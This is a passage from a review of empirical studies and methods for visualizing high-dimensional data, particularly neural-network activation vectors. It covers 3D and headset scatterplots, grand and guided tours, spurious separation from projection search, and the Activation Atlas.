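Papaphilippou and Hederman (2024), in *Empirical Study on the Use of 3D Scatterplots as 2D Figures*, tested ways to make 3D scatterplots easier to read as flat figures. They asked 57 people at a university to read the three coordinates of a marked point in a plot of ten points. Each person saw six of the 11 designs. People were least accurate when the plot had no added cues and little or no perspective. Fog that faded the distant points hardly helped. People were most accurate when lines ran from each point to at least two sides of the surrounding box.

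These lines work because they turn depth into positions on flat surfaces, which people read well. But they suit ten points much better than ten thousand, which would need at least 20,000 lines. For a large cloud on an ordinary screen, the practical alternative is to let people rotate it, which gives them motion parallax while it turns.

### Flat plots, rotatable plots and matrices of 75 datasets

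Sedlmair and colleagues compared rotatable 3D plots with single flat scatterplots and with scatterplot matrices, which are grids with one flat plot for every pair of dimensions. They had planned an ordinary user study, but a pilot with five people and six datasets suggested that the results depended mainly on the data and hardly at all on the person. They therefore used many datasets and only two people.

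Of the 75 datasets, 31 were real and 44 were artificial, including 24 with entangled classes that the researchers designed to give 3D its best chance. They applied PCA, robust PCA (which tolerates outliers), multidimensional scaling and t-SNE to each dataset. Of the 300 reductions, 28 failed because the data did not suit the method. The other 272, each drawn in three ways, gave 816 plots, the same ones that Sedlmair's team had used to test automatic separation measures.

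Two trained coders looked at every plot, in which colours marked the known classes, and scored each class from 1 (not separate at all) to 5 (clearly separate). Each coder gave 5,460 scores, which took about 80 hours over two months. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.858, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The researchers then credited the simplest plot that showed the classes well enough. A matrix counted as an improvement only if at least one class scored 2 or more points higher than in the flat plot. A rotatable plot had to beat the better of the flat plot and the matrix by the same margin. If no class scored above 2 in any plot, they recorded that none of the plots showed the classes. The table gives the number of datasets with each result.

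| Result | PCA | Robust PCA | Multidimensional scaling | t-SNE | Free choice of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat plot was good enough | 43 | 36 | 47 | 49 | 63 |
| Matrix added something | 18 | 17 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Rotatable 3D added more | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing showed the classes | 10 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Reduction failed | 1 | 13 | 2 | 12 | 0 |

When the four methods were considered separately, a flat plot was good enough for 175 of the 272 reductions, or 64%. A matrix added something in 53, and 3D added more in only 10. When the researchers assumed an analyst could switch between methods, flat plots were good enough for 63 of the 75 datasets and 3D never helped. For example, PCA and multidimensional scaling failed to separate 15 classes in 15 dimensions, but a flat t-SNE plot clearly separated all of them.

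3D scatterplots were often worse than the alternatives. With t-SNE, classes were significantly less clearly separated in 3D than in the better of the 2D scatterplot and the scatterplot matrix. Sedlmair and colleagues recommend trying another projection method first, then perhaps a scatterplot matrix. They advise against using 3D at all to check clusters in dimensionally reduced data.

One real dataset suggests why 3D did so badly. It had 102 points, six dimensions and 13 classes, and the classes became visible when PCA's second component was plotted against its third. One class scored 1 in the flat plot of the first two components, 3 in the rotatable plot and 5 in the matrix. The rotatable plot showed the same view of the second and third components to anyone looking straight along the first axis, but the coders got less out of it than out of the matrix.

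### How far the 2013 result reaches

The same example shows that the counts understate how often a third axis beats a flat plot. The class gained two points in 3D, but it wasn't counted as a win for 3D because it gained four in the matrix. The matrices could also show more than three dimensions, since the coders could choose up to 15 and chose about four on average. The table is a fair guide to which display to use, but it doesn't isolate the value of a third axis.

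The label "good enough" is also generous, because a flat plot could receive it while leaving several classes mixed together. It required only that at least one class score above 2 in some plot and that neither alternative be much better than the flat plot.

The researchers had written down beforehand that they expected 3D to rarely help with real data, and Sedlmair was one of the two coders. The coding couldn't be blind, because a coder can see whether a plot rotates. But one coder tended to prefer 3D plots and the other flat plots and matrices. They disagreed considerably about which display was most helpful for a dataset (alpha was 0.46), yet gave similar scores to individual classes, so personal taste probably didn't decide the result. However, they developed their scoring rules together over six weeks, so their agreement doesn't show that other people would see the same classes.

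Activation vectors have many more dimensions than most of the data in this study. The median dataset had seven dimensions and 500 points. Only eight of the datasets that Sedlmair and colleagues listed had more than 20 dimensions, and three of those were versions of the same car data. But these low dimension counts probably favoured 3D. Eighteen of the datasets had only three dimensions, so a 3D plot could show them without losing anything. When points vary in 20 dimensions, a third axis recovers a much smaller share of what a flat plot leaves out.

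A more serious limit is that the coders checked whether known, coloured classes were separate. This favours methods that pull classes apart even if they exaggerate the gaps, as t-SNE does. The study therefore doesn't show that flat plots are good enough for judging distances or finding unlabelled groups. Sedlmair and colleagues also didn't measure how long people took, but assumed from earlier research that 3D plots take longest to read. They tested only ordinary screens.

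### How much variance a third axis must add

A third axis reduces the loss from projection but makes the plot harder to read. Sedlmair and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Westerman and Cribbin that tested this trade-off by having people search for items in flat and 3D plots of reduced data. The flat plots worked as well or better, even when they held only 50 to 70% as much of the variance as the 3D plots.

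For PCA, a flat plot nearly always does better than that. The third component cannot explain more variance than the first or the second, so

(s₁² + s₂²) / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃²) ≥ 2/3

where s₁², s₂² and s₃² are the variances along the first three components. A flat PCA plot therefore always holds at least 67% of the variance of the 3D version. If Westerman and Cribbin's result held for every task, a third PCA axis would almost never be worth having.

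One search experiment is too little evidence to generalise that far. A component's variance is also a poor guide to whether it is interesting. For example, a 3D plot would show the group of human genotypes that isn't visible in the first two components, but so would a second 2D plot with the third component on one axis.

Other studies cited by Sedlmair and colleagues mostly agree. People who explored a 3D plot of documents could find their way around, but had trouble judging distances and became disoriented. In a browsing task, people navigated more in 3D, while those with a flat plot searched more thoroughly in about the same time. One older experiment found that 3D may help with questions that involve all three dimensions at once, but its plots had only six points. Rotatable 3D displays do often work better than flat ones for objects that are actually three-dimensional.

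### Finding clusters in a headset

A headset adds stereo vision and lets people walk around the data, so it might succeed where a screen fails. *The Impact of Immersion on Cluster Identification Tasks* (Kraus, Weiler and colleagues, 2019) found strong evidence for this, though under favourable conditions. Eighteen people pointed out and counted the clusters in sets of identical dots. Some clusters were compact, and others formed spirals, rings or winding tubes. Each dataset also had 1,000 or 3,000 randomly scattered dots.

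Every participant used four displays. On a monitor, they saw a static scatterplot matrix and a 3D plot that they could rotate. In a headset, they walked around a one-metre cube of dots on a virtual table and stood inside a three-metre cube that filled the room.

| Display | Clusters missed (median) | Average time | Clusters later misremembered | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix on a monitor | 16.7% | 90 seconds | 43% | none |
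| 3D plot on a monitor | 14.3% | 62 seconds | 33% | 33% |
| Virtual table | 0% | 72 seconds | 0% | 50% |
| Virtual room | 0% | 75 seconds | 20% | 17% |

The two figures for the monitor mean that people missed one cluster in six and one in seven. People made significantly more errors with the matrix than with any other display. Kraus and colleagues report no significant difference in errors between the headset and the 3D plot on a monitor, so the headset's own benefit is less certain than it appears from the medians.

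The other columns are weaker evidence. The displays differed in time overall, but no pair differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The memory figures measure how often people failed to recall the correct shape of a cluster they had found, and they come from only about four people per display. Most participants had tried virtual reality before, but two-thirds had little or no experience with scatterplot matrices, which may have made the matrix slower and less popular.

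These results seem to contradict the 2013 study, but the two studies used very different data. Kraus and colleagues created their clusters in three dimensions, so each flat view in the matrix left out only one dimension and the 3D displays left out none. Any display of activation vectors leaves out nearly all of their dimensions, and a third axis shows only one more.

Kraus and colleagues also didn't try another flat projection, the remedy that worked best in 2013. They decided against a PCA plot because it can merge clusters. In one of their examples, only four of the six clusters were clearly visible after PCA. They avoided t-SNE because people would have had to adjust its settings for each dataset. These choices are reasonable for a study of immersion, but they leave open whether the headset, which beat a grid of unprocessed flat views, would also have beaten a good flat projection.

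### Accuracy, time and comfort with projected data

Wagner Filho, Rey and colleagues, in *Immersive Analytics of Dimensionally-Reduced Data Scatterplots*, studied a case closer to plotting activations. They used dimensionality reduction to turn politicians' high-dimensional voting records into points in two or three dimensions. People viewed the points in a flat plot, a 3D plot with a mouse and keyboard, or a 3D plot in a headset. The people looked for the nearest neighbour of a point, the nearest class and the outliers of a class, and compared pairs of classes.

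According to Kraus and colleagues, people were only slightly more accurate with the 3D plot in the headset, despite its extra axis. They found the headset more engaging, but they were faster with the flat plot and found it slightly more intuitive.

*Evaluating Immersive Approaches to Multidimensional Information Visualization*, a later dissertation by Wagner Filho, Freitas and Nedel, found that people needed less effort and less navigation to find information in a headset, but were slow and often felt unwell. The researchers then built VirtualDesk, in which the analyst sits at a virtual copy of their own desk and handles a small plot within arm's reach. In a second study, this set-up was much more comfortable, with little or no loss of time. The discomfort therefore came at least partly from how people had to move through the data.

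Headsets have another source of discomfort, which remains even when the viewer works at a desk. The viewer's eyes turn inwards to match a virtual object's apparent distance, but they must focus at the display's fixed distance. In the real world, these distances are the same. The mismatch can tire people, which matters for analysts who might look at plots for hours.

Smaller studies have tended to favour immersion. According to *Optimizing Performance and Satisfaction in Matching and Movement Tasks in Virtual Reality* (2021), Raja and colleagues compared four levels of immersion in 2004 in a CAVE, a room with images projected onto its walls. People viewed data and completed tasks best with images on all four walls and a view that followed their head movements. With only four participants, one unusually quick or slow person could have changed the order of the results, so the study is best seen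 as a pilot.

In 2018 Millais and colleagues showed 16 people two kinds of 3D plot, one of them a scatterplot. Half the participants used a screen and half used a headset, and the workload was almost equal for the two groups, according to the review *Visualization in virtual reality* (2022). The review also describes a 2020 comparison of heat maps, which show values as colours or heights on a grid. Flat heat maps were better for reading and comparing single values, while 3D heat maps in a headset led to fewer errors in tasks that required an overview.

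In these studies, participants using a headset are slightly more accurate on some tasks but usually slower. Enjoyment is the most consistent benefit, but it is poor evidence of understanding. Most participants use these displays for about an hour, so some of the appeal may be novelty.

### Moving through a large plot

Viewers have to move to use motion parallax, and this takes effort in a room-sized plot. A cluster may be behind them or above their head, and they have to walk to check it. *Embodied Navigation in Immersive Abstract Data Visualization* (2020) compares ways to reduce this effort. In one version, people walked through a room-sized 3D scatterplot or pointed to a place to jump there. In another, they could shrink or enlarge the plot. The experiment tested both versions with and without a miniature overview of the data.

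In one task, people saw two pairs of marked points and decided which pair was farther apart. The two distances differed by 10%. In the harder trials, the points in a pair were up to three-quarters of the plot's width apart, so people had to find all the marked points before they could compare the distances.

Both zooming and the overview were better than walking and jumping alone, though which of the two was better depended on the task. The tasks were designed to require a lot of navigation. Someone counting the large groups in a cloud would need less, and could probably see them from outside. The experiment did not include a flat plot for comparison, so it can help someone design a headset display but not decide whether to use one.

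A headset can also show many separate plots instead of one large one. Derksen, Kuhlen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalism or Creative Chaos?*, had people arrange scatterplots around themselves in a virtual space and tested whether they remembered where each one was. The space was empty, had a single desk, or was a furnished office. Here, depth organises the plots and doesn't need to represent a dimension of the data.

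### A headset study of neural activations

At least one controlled study has shown people neural activations in a headset. Yang and colleagues, whose virtual plot was described above, trained one network to answer questions about short texts and another to classify photographs into ten categories. They saved each network after every pass through its training data, giving them versions that ranged from poor to good. They then ran test inputs through each version, collected the activation vectors from the last hidden layer, and used t-SNE to reduce them to two or three dimensions.

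Each dot stood for one input, and its colour showed the correct class. Participants estimated from the plot alone what percentage of the inputs the network had classified correctly. Each colour forms its own cluster if the network is good, but the colours mix if it is poor.

Yang and colleagues tested 52 conditions, which differed in the device (a monitor or a headset), whether the view could move, the shading of the dots, the use of perspective, and the number of dimensions. The 32 participants all had some background in machine learning or data science. Each person saw plots from only one of the networks, in 26 conditions with four trials each. The analysis covered 3,320 trials.

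Yang and colleagues found that people generally made fewer errors when they could move the view, though adding other cues to movement sometimes increased errors. Most effects on accuracy were small. The effects on time were clearer. People took longer with a headset, with a moving view and with a third dimension. The researchers suspect that most depth cues make little difference to this kind of task unless they change how people think about the data.

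This is the most relevant experiment for anyone considering a headset for viewing activations, and it gives little reason to buy one. The useful cue was movement, which a mouse and monitor also provide. But the task was narrow. Nobody needs to estimate a network's accuracy from a plot, because a computer can calculate it exactly. The plots showed the last hidden layer, where classes are usually most separate, and the colours told people what to look for. The experiment didn't test whether a headset helps people notice an unknown group, a curve or an unexpected gap in an earlier layer.

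The comparison of two and three dimensions was also uneven. The flat plots made up only four of the 52 conditions, and all of them were still, with plain dots and no perspective. Yang and colleagues did at least use the same projection method for both, unlike many earlier studies. They had also tried PCA, but its clusters were impossible to tell apart.

### What scientists hope for

Researchers remain interested in headsets despite these results. Nafis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaborative Immersive Visualization & Analytics for High-Dimensional Scientific Data*, interviewed 20 experts who regularly work with high-dimensional data, including climate researchers, medical researchers and financial analysts. The interviews lasted 60 to 75 minutes and included videos of immersive systems. Fourteen of the experts used Python, so most were familiar with code and flat plots.

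The researchers were mainly interested in teamwork. The experts said that separate tools make it hard for a group to look at the same data together, and saw shared virtual spaces as a possible solution. They also expected problems with usability and ethics. Nafis and colleagues note that only about 15 of 127 immersive systems in an earlier survey were designed for collaboration.

This argument for headsets is separate from the one about better depth perception. Two people who can point at the same cluster may work together more easily, even if neither sees it any better. The interviews show that some experts want this, but they do not test whether it helps. The experts needed no headset experience to take part, and they reacted to videos rather than analysing their own data. A shared flat plot on a large screen might offer much of the same benefit.

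### Learning to judge four dimensions

A more ambitious hope is that people could learn to see beyond three dimensions. Two experiments suggest that they can, to a limited extent.

Aflalo and Graziano (2008), in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, had people practise in a computer-generated maze with four spatial dimensions. After following a winding corridor to its end, participants had to point back towards the start, which they could no longer see. This standard test of spatial ability requires people to keep track of how far they have gone in each dimension. With practice, participants learned to point back accurately. Aflalo and Graziano suggest that the brain uses general rules for navigation that it can adapt to other spaces, rather than a fixed three-dimensional map.

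Ambinder, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Human Four-Dimensional Spatial Intuition in Virtual Reality*, tested simpler judgements. People with basic knowledge of geometry judged the lengths of line segments in a four-dimensional space and the angles between them, with little practice and no feedback on their answers. Suppose a segment covers 2, 2, 1 and 4 units along the four dimensions. Its length is √(4 + 4 + 1 + 16) = 5, but someone who ignored the fourth dimension would see a length of 3. Participants' answers reflected the fourth dimension as well as the other three.

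These are real achievements, but both experiments used connected objects with few parts. A corridor leads the traveller from one place to the next, and a line segment has only two ends. A cloud of activation vectors has no walls or edges, and an analyst has to judge thousands of points together. Neither experiment tested whether people can find clusters in a four-dimensional cloud.

Even perfect four-dimensional vision would not help much with activations. Suppose the difference between two vectors is spread evenly over 20 dimensions, which is close to the estimates for language models. Three dimensions show √(3/20), or 39%, of the distance between them, and a fourth raises this to 45%. A person would need to see 17 dimensions at once to see 90% of the distance. Navigation also gets harder, because pointing back to the start of a 100-dimensional maze would require keeping track of 100 distances.

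The experiments are more encouraging for data that vary in only four or five dimensions, such as some of the curves found in language models. The informal trials of ndisp also suggest that people can use such a display without understanding its geometry.

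## Animated and hand-steered views

A headset adds only one dimension to a flat plot, but an animation can show many by showing different ones at different times. A tour moves smoothly through many linear projections of the same data, like the changing shadow of a slowly turning object. In the early 1970s, the program PRIM-9 let people rotate data by hand, and in 1985 Daniel Asimov introduced an automatic version, the grand tour.

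### How a tour moves

Let X be a table of activation vectors with one row per input and p columns, centred so that each column averages zero. Each frame of a tour plots

Y = XA

where A is a p × 2 matrix. Its two columns have length 1 and are at right angles, and each row of Y is the position of one dot. In a flat PCA plot, the columns of A are the first two eigenvectors. A tour keeps X fixed and changes A slightly from frame to frame.

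Cook, Laa and Valencia (2018), in *Dynamical projections for the visualization of PDFSense data*, explain how to get from one plane to another. If A₀ is the starting matrix and A₁ the target, the singular values λ₁ and λ₂ of A₀ᵀA₁ give two principal angles, τᵢ = arccos λᵢ. These are the smallest angles through which the starting plane can turn to reach the target. The calculation also pairs each direction bᵢ in the starting plane with a direction cᵢ, at right angles to it, towards which it must turn. At time t, from 0 to 1, the new direction is

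bᵢ(t) = cos(tτᵢ) bᵢ + sin(tτᵢ) cᵢ

Suppose a plot of three-dimensional data shows x₁ across and x₂ up, and the target view shows x₁ across and x₃ up. The principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, so the horizontal axis stays fixed and the vertical axis turns from x₂ to x₃. Halfway through, the vertical axis shows (x₂ + x₃)/√2. A point at (1, 2, 4) therefore moves from a height of 2, through 4.24, to 4. Averaging the two matrices would instead give a height of 3 at the midpoint, because the averaged column is only 0.71 long. The picture would shrink and swell during the animation.

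### Random, guided and manual routes

A grand tour picks its target planes at random, with every plane equally likely. The program draws p numbers from a normal distribution, one per dimension, and scales the result to length 1 to get a direction. It then draws a second direction and removes its component along the first, so that the two are perpendicular.

A guided tour uses projection pursuit to search for the plane that scores highest on some property, such as clumps, holes or the separation of labelled classes. *A Review of the State-of-the-Art on Tours for Dynamic Visualization* (Lee, Cook and colleagues, 2021) also describes a little tour, which visits the original variables in pairs, and a local tour, which rocks back and forth around one view.

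In a manual tour, the user chooses a variable and rotates it into or out of the projection. If rotating the variable out closes a gap between two clusters, the gap depended on that variable. The R package *spinifex* provides such tours. Manual control works best for examining a view the user has already found. As *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours* (2022) points out, nobody can steer through all possible projections.

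### Following a selection from view to view

A viewer who notices a group in one frame may lose track of it a few seconds later. The usual remedy is to stop the tour, colour the group and start the tour again. The review of tours gives an example from particle physics, where the data form a triangle with two straight strands extending from each corner. The analyst coloured each strand when it separated from the rest, and by the end the colours showed the whole shape.

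Colours can also link a tour to another plot. Lee, Laa and Cook (2020) present liminal in *Casting Multiple Shadows*. The program shows a tour beside a t-SNE plot, and selecting points in either view highlights them in the other. They tried it on 3,000 simulated points along a branching tree in 100 dimensions, touring the first 12 principal components, which explained about 70% of the variance. t-SNE broke the tree's main branch into three pieces, but the tour showed it as a single branch connected to all the others. After they changed the t-SNE settings, the tips of two branches appeared close together. Selecting them showed that they were at opposite ends of the tree.

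The tour was less useful for finding small clusters. In another simulated dataset, t-SNE clearly separated three small clusters that were hard to see in the tour until the analyst zoomed in and highlighted them. In data from 4,590 mouse retina cells, t-SNE spread out four groups that clumped together in a tour of the first five components, which held only about 20% of the variance. So it makes sense to use t-SNE to suggest groups and a tour to check how they are arranged. Neither view shows whether a group missing from the tour would appear in the components left out.

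### Comparing training steps and layers

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) applied tours to small image classifiers in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*. They trained networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and photographs of ten kinds of object, and saved the activations after each of 99 passes through the training data. The final layer gives ten probabilities, one per class, so each image is a point in ten dimensions.

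PCA helped little here because the classes have similar numbers of images and the third component was about as informative as the first two. In t-SNE and UMAP, each dot's position depends on all the other points, so the whole picture can change when only one class does. The digit network began to stabilise at pass 30, but its t-SNE and UMAP pictures still changed considerably across passes 30, 31 and 32.

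A linear projection avoids this if the projection matrix A stays the same. When an activation vector changes from x to x′, its dot moves by (x′ − x)A, which can't be longer than the change in the vector, and dots whose vectors haven't changed stay still. With a fixed view, Li and colleagues could see that the network learned to recognise the digit 1 at pass 14 and the digit 7 at pass 21. They acknowledge that a line chart of the errors for each digit also shows this, but someone has to think to draw it.

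They also added a handle for each class, which marks where an image would land if the network were completely certain of that class. Users can drag the handles to change the projection. Suppose the handles for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots are at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 6). An image with a probability of one half for sandals and one half for sneakers lands at (3, 0), halfway between their handles. An image with equal probabilities for all three classes lands at (3, 2), in the middle of the triangle formed by the handles.

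Most of the footwear images were near the edges of their triangle, so the network usually confused only two kinds of shoe at a time. Pullovers, coats and shirts filled their triangle, which Li and colleagues took as confusion among all three. UMAP isolated the three kinds of footwear but did not distinguish confusion between two classes from confusion among three. However, an image in the middle of a triangle could also belong to a fourth class whose handle is there, and the image's ten probabilities would show whether it does.

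Comparing layers is harder, because each layer has its own coordinates. For example, a layer that reverses the sign of both numbers in a two-number vector only rotates the cloud of dots by 180 degrees. But if an animation moves every dot in a straight line from its old position to its new one, the dots all pass through the centre at the same time, and the cloud appears to collapse.

Li and colleagues used singular value decomposition to align the layers. It factors any weight matrix M into UΣVᵀ, which is a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation. A tour rotates the data anyway, so they left out the rotations and animated only the stretch, from xU to xUΣ. With the layers aligned, they traced the separation between shoes and other clothes back to layer 5. The hidden rotations may matter, though, because the nonlinear functions between layers mostly act on each coordinate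 separately, so their effect depends on the data's orientation.

In one experiment, 89 images of the digit 8 were altered step by step until the network classified them as 0. In the final layer, the altered images moved to the corner for 0. Just before the network converted its scores to probabilities, though, they were still near the boundary between the two classes, in a separate plane. A plot of only the final probabilities would not have shown this difference between the altered images and genuine zeros.

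These networks were small, and Li and colleagues recognised that wide layers would be a problem. For larger networks, Li and Scheidegger (2021), in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, first applied UMAP and then toured its output, which had 15 dimensions according to the review. UMAP should lose less information in 15 dimensions than in two, but the tour still shows the data as distorted by UMAP.

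Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, kept the whole process linear. For each class, they found the direction in which its activation vectors varied most, and used pairs of these directions as stops on a guided tour. In the network for photographs, the early layers represented cars and trucks along nearly parallel directions. By layers 46 and 50, the two clouds pointed more than 90 degrees apart, as if these easily confused classes were opposites. The tour could show this angle correctly because its axes are at right angles in the activation space, whereas a plot of the car scores against the truck scores draws the two class directions at right angles whatever their true angle.

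### Steering through millions of points

*dtour* combines several kinds of tour in one display. Small previews of selected projections surround a large scatterplot, and a circular slider moves the large plot smoothly from one projection to the next, forwards or backwards. The user can also drag the axes, select points with a lasso or start a grand tour. On a 2021 laptop, the program runs at 60 frames a second with up to five million points and at 25 frames a second with 20 million points.

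The slider can also connect layouts that are not linear projections. One example arranges 70,000 pictures of clothing in a series of layouts, from strong attraction between neighbours to strong repulsion. In the layout that resembles UMAP, a tight cluster of 96 pictures lies among the shirts, dresses and pullovers, far from the main group of trousers. The developers selected this cluster and moved the slider back to a layout with more attraction, where the 96 points spread out. All of them were short trousers, which have a compact outline like that of a top.

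The developers call the tight cluster an artefact of repulsion. That is a fair account of its tightness, but the cluster contained 96 pictures of the same unusual kind, so the UMAP-like layout showed a real group. Dismissing a group because it dissolves in another layout would be a mistake. Two still plots with linked selection would also have revealed the change. In this sort of tour, only the selected layouts are meaningful, and the frames between them help the viewer follow the points.

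In another example, the developers showed a tour of eight principal components of data from 276,000 mouse brain cells beside a UMAP plot. UMAP split one type of cell into two distant clusters, but the cells stayed together throughout the tour. The developers conclude that UMAP created the split. Their conclusion is plausible but not certain, because the tour went through the components in successive pairs. If two clusters differ equally along all eight components, a plot of any two components shows only half the distance between the clusters (√(2/8) = 0.5), which may not be enough to leave a gap.

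The paper on dtour reports no user study. Its examples show what the developers found with dtour, but not whether other analysts would find the same things or find them faster than with still plots.

### Why random views show less in more dimensions

The matrix A has 2p numbers, but its two vectors must have fixed lengths and be perpendicular, which removes three degrees of freedom. Rotating the picture within its own plane shows nothing new, which removes a fourth. The set of possible planes therefore has 2p − 4 dimensions: 2 for three-dimensional data, 16 for 10 dimensions, 124 for 64 and 8,188 for 4,096.

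Cook and colleagues admit that a tour would take forever to show every plane, but say that it comes within a chosen angle of all of them fairly soon, depending on the number of dimensions. The time needed rises very steeply with that number. As a crude estimate, suppose three settings along each dimension of the set of planes are enough, and the tour shows one combination per second. The tour would then take 9 seconds for three-dimensional data, almost two hours for six dimensions, about 16 months for ten, and about 10^59 seconds for 64.

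A tour doesn't have to show every plane, only one that reveals the structure. Suppose two equal, round clusters have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 6 apart. They merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than 2 apart in the picture. The chance that a random plane keeps them that far apart is

(1 − 1/9)^((p − 2)/2)

The chance that a random view shows at least a third of the distance between two clusters is 62% in ten dimensions, 2.6% in 64 and about one in 10^105 in 4,096. The clusters are equally distinct in all three cases, but nobody would ever see them separate in a grand tour of 4,096 dimensions.

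Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved more generally that, under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data look approximately Gaussian. Meckes (2009), in *Approximation of Projections of Random Vectors*, states the conditions for projections onto a line: nearly all the vectors must have about the same length, and nearly all pairs must be close to perpendicular. The paper also extends the result to planes.

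This happens because a vector's position along a random direction is a sum of many small terms, so it is approximately normal. The positions of vectors of equal length have the same spread, and those of vectors at right angles are nearly independent. A plot of thousands of such vectors therefore looks like thousands of independent draws from one normal distribution.

Every corner of a 4,096-dimensional cube has coordinates of −1 or 1, so a plot of any two coordinates has dots in only four places. But a random projection of 10,000 randomly chosen corners looks like a round, featureless cloud. An analyst who watched a grand tour of these points for an hour would probably conclude that they had no structure.

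Activation vectors don't always meet the conditions. If they lie on a ring in a single plane, for example, most pairs are far from right angles, and almost every projection shows an ellipse. Tours should therefore work better for data of low intrinsic dimension, as long as variation in the other directions doesn't hide the shape.

Dots also pile up near the centre. A vector of length 1 in p dimensions typically lands about √(2/p) from the centre, or 0.45 in ten dimensions, 0.18 in 64 and 0.02 in 4,096. The review of tours describes a display that compensates by spreading out the centre, which revealed the word "EUREKA" hidden in an artificial dataset about pollen. A slice tour highlights points close to the current plane and can reveal hollow shapes. In 64 dimensions, however, most points lie about 98% of their length away from any given plane, so hardly any are close enough to highlight.

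Hand-steering also gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. The squared lengths of the axis handles always add up to 2, so with 64 axes a typical handle is only 0.18 long and overlaps many others near the centre. Handles become awkward somewhere above ten dimensions, and they had to be abandoned in ndisp at 64.

The practical answer is to run PCA first and tour perhaps five to ten components, but the tour can't show any variance that PCA discards. For the Wikipedia paragraphs plotted by de Bodt and colleagues, the first two components hold 6.6% of the variance, so the first ten can hold at most 33%.

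### Separation that a search creates

A guided tour avoids waiting for a lucky view, but a powerful search can find separation where there is none. Suppose someone gives each of n activation vectors a random label, 1 or −1, and looks for a direction w and a constant b such that

w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every vector xᵢ with label yᵢ. This is a system of n equations with p + 1 unknowns. If n is no more than p + 1 and the points are in general position (with no accidental alignments), it always has a solution. All the points labelled 1 then land on one spot and all those labelled −1 on another. Any 4,097 such points in a 4,096-dimensional space therefore have a view that separates two meaningless groups perfectly. The 2,000 images that Rauber and colleagues used would be well within this limit for their 4,096-neuron layer.

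Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 10,000 vectors, two random halves will almost certainly not separate perfectly, but the best linear fit to their labels still explains, on average, p/(n − 1) of the label variance, which here is 41%. The centres of the two halves then appear about 1.7 standard deviations apart, and a single cut between them puts about 80% of the points on the correct side. If the halves were coloured differently, the plot would seem to show a real difference between them.

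A simple control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search, including any choice of components or settings. If the real labels give more separation than all of 99 shuffled searches, the chance of that happening with meaningless labels is 1 in 100. If the shuffled views show about as much separation, the original view is no evidence of a real difference.

It also helps to choose the view using half of the data, then draw the other half in it. If the labels are random, the two groups will overlap completely in the second half. Hoyt and Owen point out that a linear projection can take new points without moving the old ones, which t-SNE can't do.

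When the search looks for clumps in unlabelled data, there are no labels to shuffle, so the analyst can run the same search on random points from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix as the data. Hand-steering needs a control too, because a person who drags the axes until two colours separate is also searching. That person should spend as long trying to separate shuffled colours, preferably without knowing which colouring is real.

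### Does motion help, or control?

Few experiments have tested tours on people. For the main one, *A Study on a User-Controlled Radial Tour for Variable Importance* (2023), Spyrison, Cook and Marriott recruited 108 people online, all with university degrees but mostly new to such plots, and collected 648 answers. Each person saw clusters in four or six dimensions and had up to a minute to mark the variables that contributed more than average to separating two of the clusters.

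Each participant used three displays. With PCA, they could choose any two of the first four components, and the plot jumped to the new view. With the grand tour, they watched a 15-second clip up to four times. With the radial tour, a simple form of manual tour, they chose a variable and watched it rotate fully into the view, out of it and back.

| Display | Smooth motion | User control | Score compared with PCA |
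|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | no | choice of components | – |
| Grand tour | yes | none, except replaying | +0.06 (p = 0.104) |
| Radial tour | yes | choice of variable | +0.14 (p < 0.001) |

The score rises with correct choices and falls with wrong ones. When one of four variables accounts for all the separation, a perfect answer scores about 0.56, so a gain of 0.14 is substantial. But the gain fell to about 0.02 when the separation was split unequally between two variables. Spyrison and colleagues suspect that the starting view gave too little weight to the variable with the smaller share.

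The results suggest, but don't establish, that control matters more than motion. The grand tour's clip may never have shown a useful view, and its motion was choppy at five frames a second. The radial tour also suits this task unusually well, since removing a variable directly tests whether it matters. Nobody saw the radial tour's views as separate stills, so the results don't show how much its motion contributed. An advantage in six dimensions is also weak evidence of an advantage in 64.

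Spyrison and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which 15 people watched grand tours of six-dimensional data. The participants identified clusters more accurately in stereoscopic 3D than on a flat monitor, but took much longer. The view moved on both displays, so the study didn't test whether motion helped. In the headset experiment by Yang and colleagues, people generally judged activation plots more accurately when they could move the view, but this may have been because they controlled the motion rather than because they saw it.

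Tours are supposed to help people follow points between views, but none of these studies measured how many points people could follow or how well they remembered earlier frames. In laboratory tests, people can usually follow only about four or five identical dots moving independently among others. In a tour, the dots in a tight cluster move together, so people can follow the cluster as a whole, but it is still unrealistic to expect anyone to track hundreds of scattered points without colouring them first.

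Viewers have to remember less with still plots, because they can look back and forth between them. Li and colleagues found no general agreement in earlier research on whether animation or still plots work better. dtour offers both, and its slider lets the viewer return to any earlier view. A useful experiment would show people the same activation vectors with the same linked colours, with the views either animated or side by side, and count the planted groups they found.

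## What plots of activations have revealed and missed

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence on whether plots help is what researchers have found with them and how well those findings have held up in other tests.

### The Activation Atlas

The Activation Atlas, presented in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), is a map of what one layer of an image classifier responds to. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues ran a million photographs through the network InceptionV1 and kept the activation vector for one random position in each. They used UMAP to arrange the vectors, which can have 512 numbers each, on a plane. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and, for each average, generated an image that produces a similar vector. The atlas shows these small images in a grid instead of plotting a dot for each vector. In a middle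 layer, animal heads give way to fur, legs, bare ground and water, while people and printed text appear on the other side.

They also estimated how much each activation vector h contributes to a class such as "great white shark":

contribution = h · g

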